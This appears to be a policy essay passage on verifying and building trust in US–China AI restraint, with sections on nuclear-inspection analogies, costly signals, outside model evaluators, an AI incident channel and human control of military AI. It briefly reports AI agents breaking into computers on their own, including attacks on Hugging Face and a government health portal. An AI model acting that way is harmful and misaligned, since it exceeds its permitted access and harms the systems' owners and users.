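In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to use distinct hardware or carry marks that others can verify. Companies would join to keep access to rich markets. With such rules, inspectors would not have to look as closely at everything else, but a secret military project would be the least likely to follow them.

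### How nuclear inspection compares

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear materials by counting them. Its inspectors weigh and sample uranium and plutonium, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with earlier records. They work with fixed quantities that roughly correspond to one bomb, such as eight kilograms of plutonium.

Material that goes missing from a nuclear plant stays missing, so inspectors can discover the loss later. But a chip used for a forbidden training run last month looks the same today as one used to answer customers' questions, so inspectors can't tell them apart unless someone kept a record. The fixed quantities used in nuclear safeguards don't carry over to computing either. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given model every year, a cap on training runs must also fall by half every year to keep ruling out that model.

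Nuclear inspection has never been perfect. In a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measuring error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. States responded by giving the International Atomic Energy Agency wider powers to look for undeclared work. AI verification could likewise start with known gaps if small-scale cheating gave little advantage. It would give little advantage in most military uses, but perhaps not in recursive self-improvement, where a modest hidden stock of chips and a better method might be enough.

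Verification would be easier for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect, because many countries mine uranium, but very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and even fewer make the machines that produce them. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at the factory more easily than they could trace existing ones. The count would become less useful as China built its own chip industry, which American export controls have encouraged it to do.

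Inspections that give only a yes or no also have a precedent. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. A barrier hid the measurements, and inspectors saw only a light showing the result. The equipment worked in demonstrations, but the two governments never put it into use, which suggests that technology that makes an agreement possible is not enough if governments don't want one.

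### Signals a greedy party would not send

Governments that are not ready for inspections can still try to reassure each other. Kydd's costly signals work only if they are a greater sacrifice for a greedy party than for a peaceful one.

Suppose a peaceful party and a greedy one would each gain 5 from being trusted. If a concession would make each of them lose 3, both will make it, and if each would lose 8, neither will. An observer learns nothing in either case. But if the peaceful party would lose 3 and the greedy one 8, only the peaceful party will make the concession, and the observer can tell them apart. In practice, the gap between their losses may need to be larger, because a greedy party can exploit trust and so may gain more from it. If it would gain 9, it would accept the loss of 8 and deceive the observer.

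In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers. A country needs tanks and river-crossing units near the border to invade Western Europe, but it can defend itself without many of them. The announcement persuaded many Western officials who had ignored decades of speeches about peace.

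### Evaluators inside companies

The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September could pass this test. Suppose evaluators would find a serious fault at a careless company 80 per cent of the time and at a careful one 10 per cent of the time, and that a company would lose 10 units of value if they found one. By admitting evaluators, the careless company would lose 8 units on average and the careful one 1. If the outside trust gained by admitting them is worth 4 units, only the careful company will let them in.

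This depends on whether evaluators can publish what they find. If a company can block a damaging report, a careless company risks almost nothing by admitting evaluators, so it will make the same promise as a careful one. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, although METR said this did not affect its conclusions. Outsiders will therefore learn little from the companies' promises until evaluators have published something a company would have preferred to hide.

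Even excellent evaluators would answer only some of rivals' questions. They could show another American company that Anthropic was testing its models properly, which would address that company's main fear about a rival's mistakes, but they would not show Beijing whether American intelligence agencies were using the same models. Chinese officials would also have little reason to trust American evaluators. They would find an international team more convincing, but the United States would then worry about theft.

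### Protection that alarms nobody

Some hedges are useful even if they don't reveal a state's intentions. Repairing software, for example, reduces the damage from an attack without making anyone else easier to attack, though a greedy state has as much reason to do it as a peaceful one.

The earlier formula for precautions shows why improving defences can be better than matching a rival. Suppose a threat has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year and would cause a loss of 1,000. If matching the rival averted half the loss and cost 2, but provoked a reaction that raised the threat's probability by 0.5 percentage points, the net gain would be 0.5. If better defences averted only 30 per cent of the loss, but cost 1 and provoked no reaction, the net gain would be 2.

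Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend something similar for the United States. (This Mueller is Karl Mueller of RAND, who also worked on the critique of MAIM, not the sceptic about military threats.) Their strategy would make the country better able to withstand a rival's AI and keep its own leaders' options open however AGI develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, over threats of preventive war.

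Resilience measures such as backup power and secure military communications would help against a stronger cyberattack, but they might be useless against a superintelligence that could invent weapons nobody had prepared for. Defences can also alarm a rival if they are good enough to remove its ability to retaliate, as Russia's reaction to American missile defence shows. Repairing hospital software would not cause such alarm, but making all of a state's military systems immune to attack might.

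Protecting model weights from theft helps every government by keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. It can also alarm a rival, because it prevents the rival from catching up by theft and from seeing how far ahead the owner is. A greedy developer gains at least as much from strong security as a peaceful one, so such security is not evidence of good intentions. A developer could reduce the alarm by telling outsiders more about what its models can do as it tightens security.

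### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leading state could offer its rival some of the benefits of AI in return for holding back. Sharing them would be evidence that the leading state only wants to be safe, because a state that wants to dominate would lose more by sharing its lead. The rival's acceptance would be much weaker evidence of its own intentions, since a rival that wants to dominate would also accept the technology and keep working in secret.

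In the 1950s Canada and the United States helped India build a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in a nuclear test in 1974. States that share AI could partly avoid this problem by selling access instead of giving away weights, since they could end access if the rival broke its promise. But a rival that gave up its own development would want something the giver could not withdraw, and the American order of June 2026, which cut off foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, showed that such access is a weak guarantee.

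The US government has shown no interest in such a bargain with China. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead. Sharing safety methods would be a more modest start, since methods for controlling AI systems reduce the danger to both countries. Both would still need to be careful, because a method that makes a system more reliable also makes it more useful to an army.

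### The dialogue and the incident channel

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to continue talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American government calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because "super intelligence" is now its name for AI in general. The Greek site InfoCom noted that the channel had no start date when the White House announced it. Neither government had specified which incidents it would cover or what information they would exchange.

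A greedy government can agree to talk as easily as a peaceful one, so agreeing reveals almost nothing about a government's intentions. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the agreement between the United States and China to hold talks has no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. It treats the talks as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that helps rivals avoid misunderstandings. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks relations between the two countries may allow little more than this.

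The channel could still prevent a war if an accident looked like an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country on its own. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face, and Australia said one had breached a government health portal. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it.

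An attacker could also call and claim that its attack was an accident, so the costly-signal test applies to each message as well as to the channel. An honest government loses little by explaining how the agent got in and helping the victim remove it, but an attacker that does so gives up its access. A caller that offers only an apology deserves less trust. However, governments have reasons to keep such details secret, since the details may reveal how a company's agents work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

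A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI agent can do serious damage in the hours that officials spend deciding whether to take a call. Automatic alerts between technical staff would be faster than a call between ministers and less embarrassing to accept.

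### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the meeting mentioned this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency said only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI "under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but much less specific.

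Bessent first spoke of "any" military decision, then said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The narrower wording might cover only the start of a war and leave out a drone that chooses its own target, which the broader wording would cover. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

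The understanding is a weak signal. A greedy state could agree to it and lose nothing, because a system that waits for an officer's approval can look the same from outside as one that doesn't, and its owner could remove the requirement during a crisis. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. On 30 September the American defence chief, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. A command that uses drones can still leave the important decisions to people, but a Chinese planner would notice that the name suggests otherwise.

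The understanding may still influence behaviour if both leaders would prefer to keep people in charge. Self-interest gives each a reason to, since a machine that starts a war by mistake would harm its owner too. But they face a trust dilemma, in which each side may automate because it expects the other to. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. A shared statement gives each leader a little more reason to expect restraint. Xi and President Biden had used the same approach in 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

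Either country could make its promise more believable by making it harder to break. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) mentions two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American armed forces. Congress has not passed them. Such a law would not let China inspect American weapons, but repealing it would take a vote that Beijing could see. A government that expected to hand military decisions to machines would be more reluctant to accept the law than one that did not.
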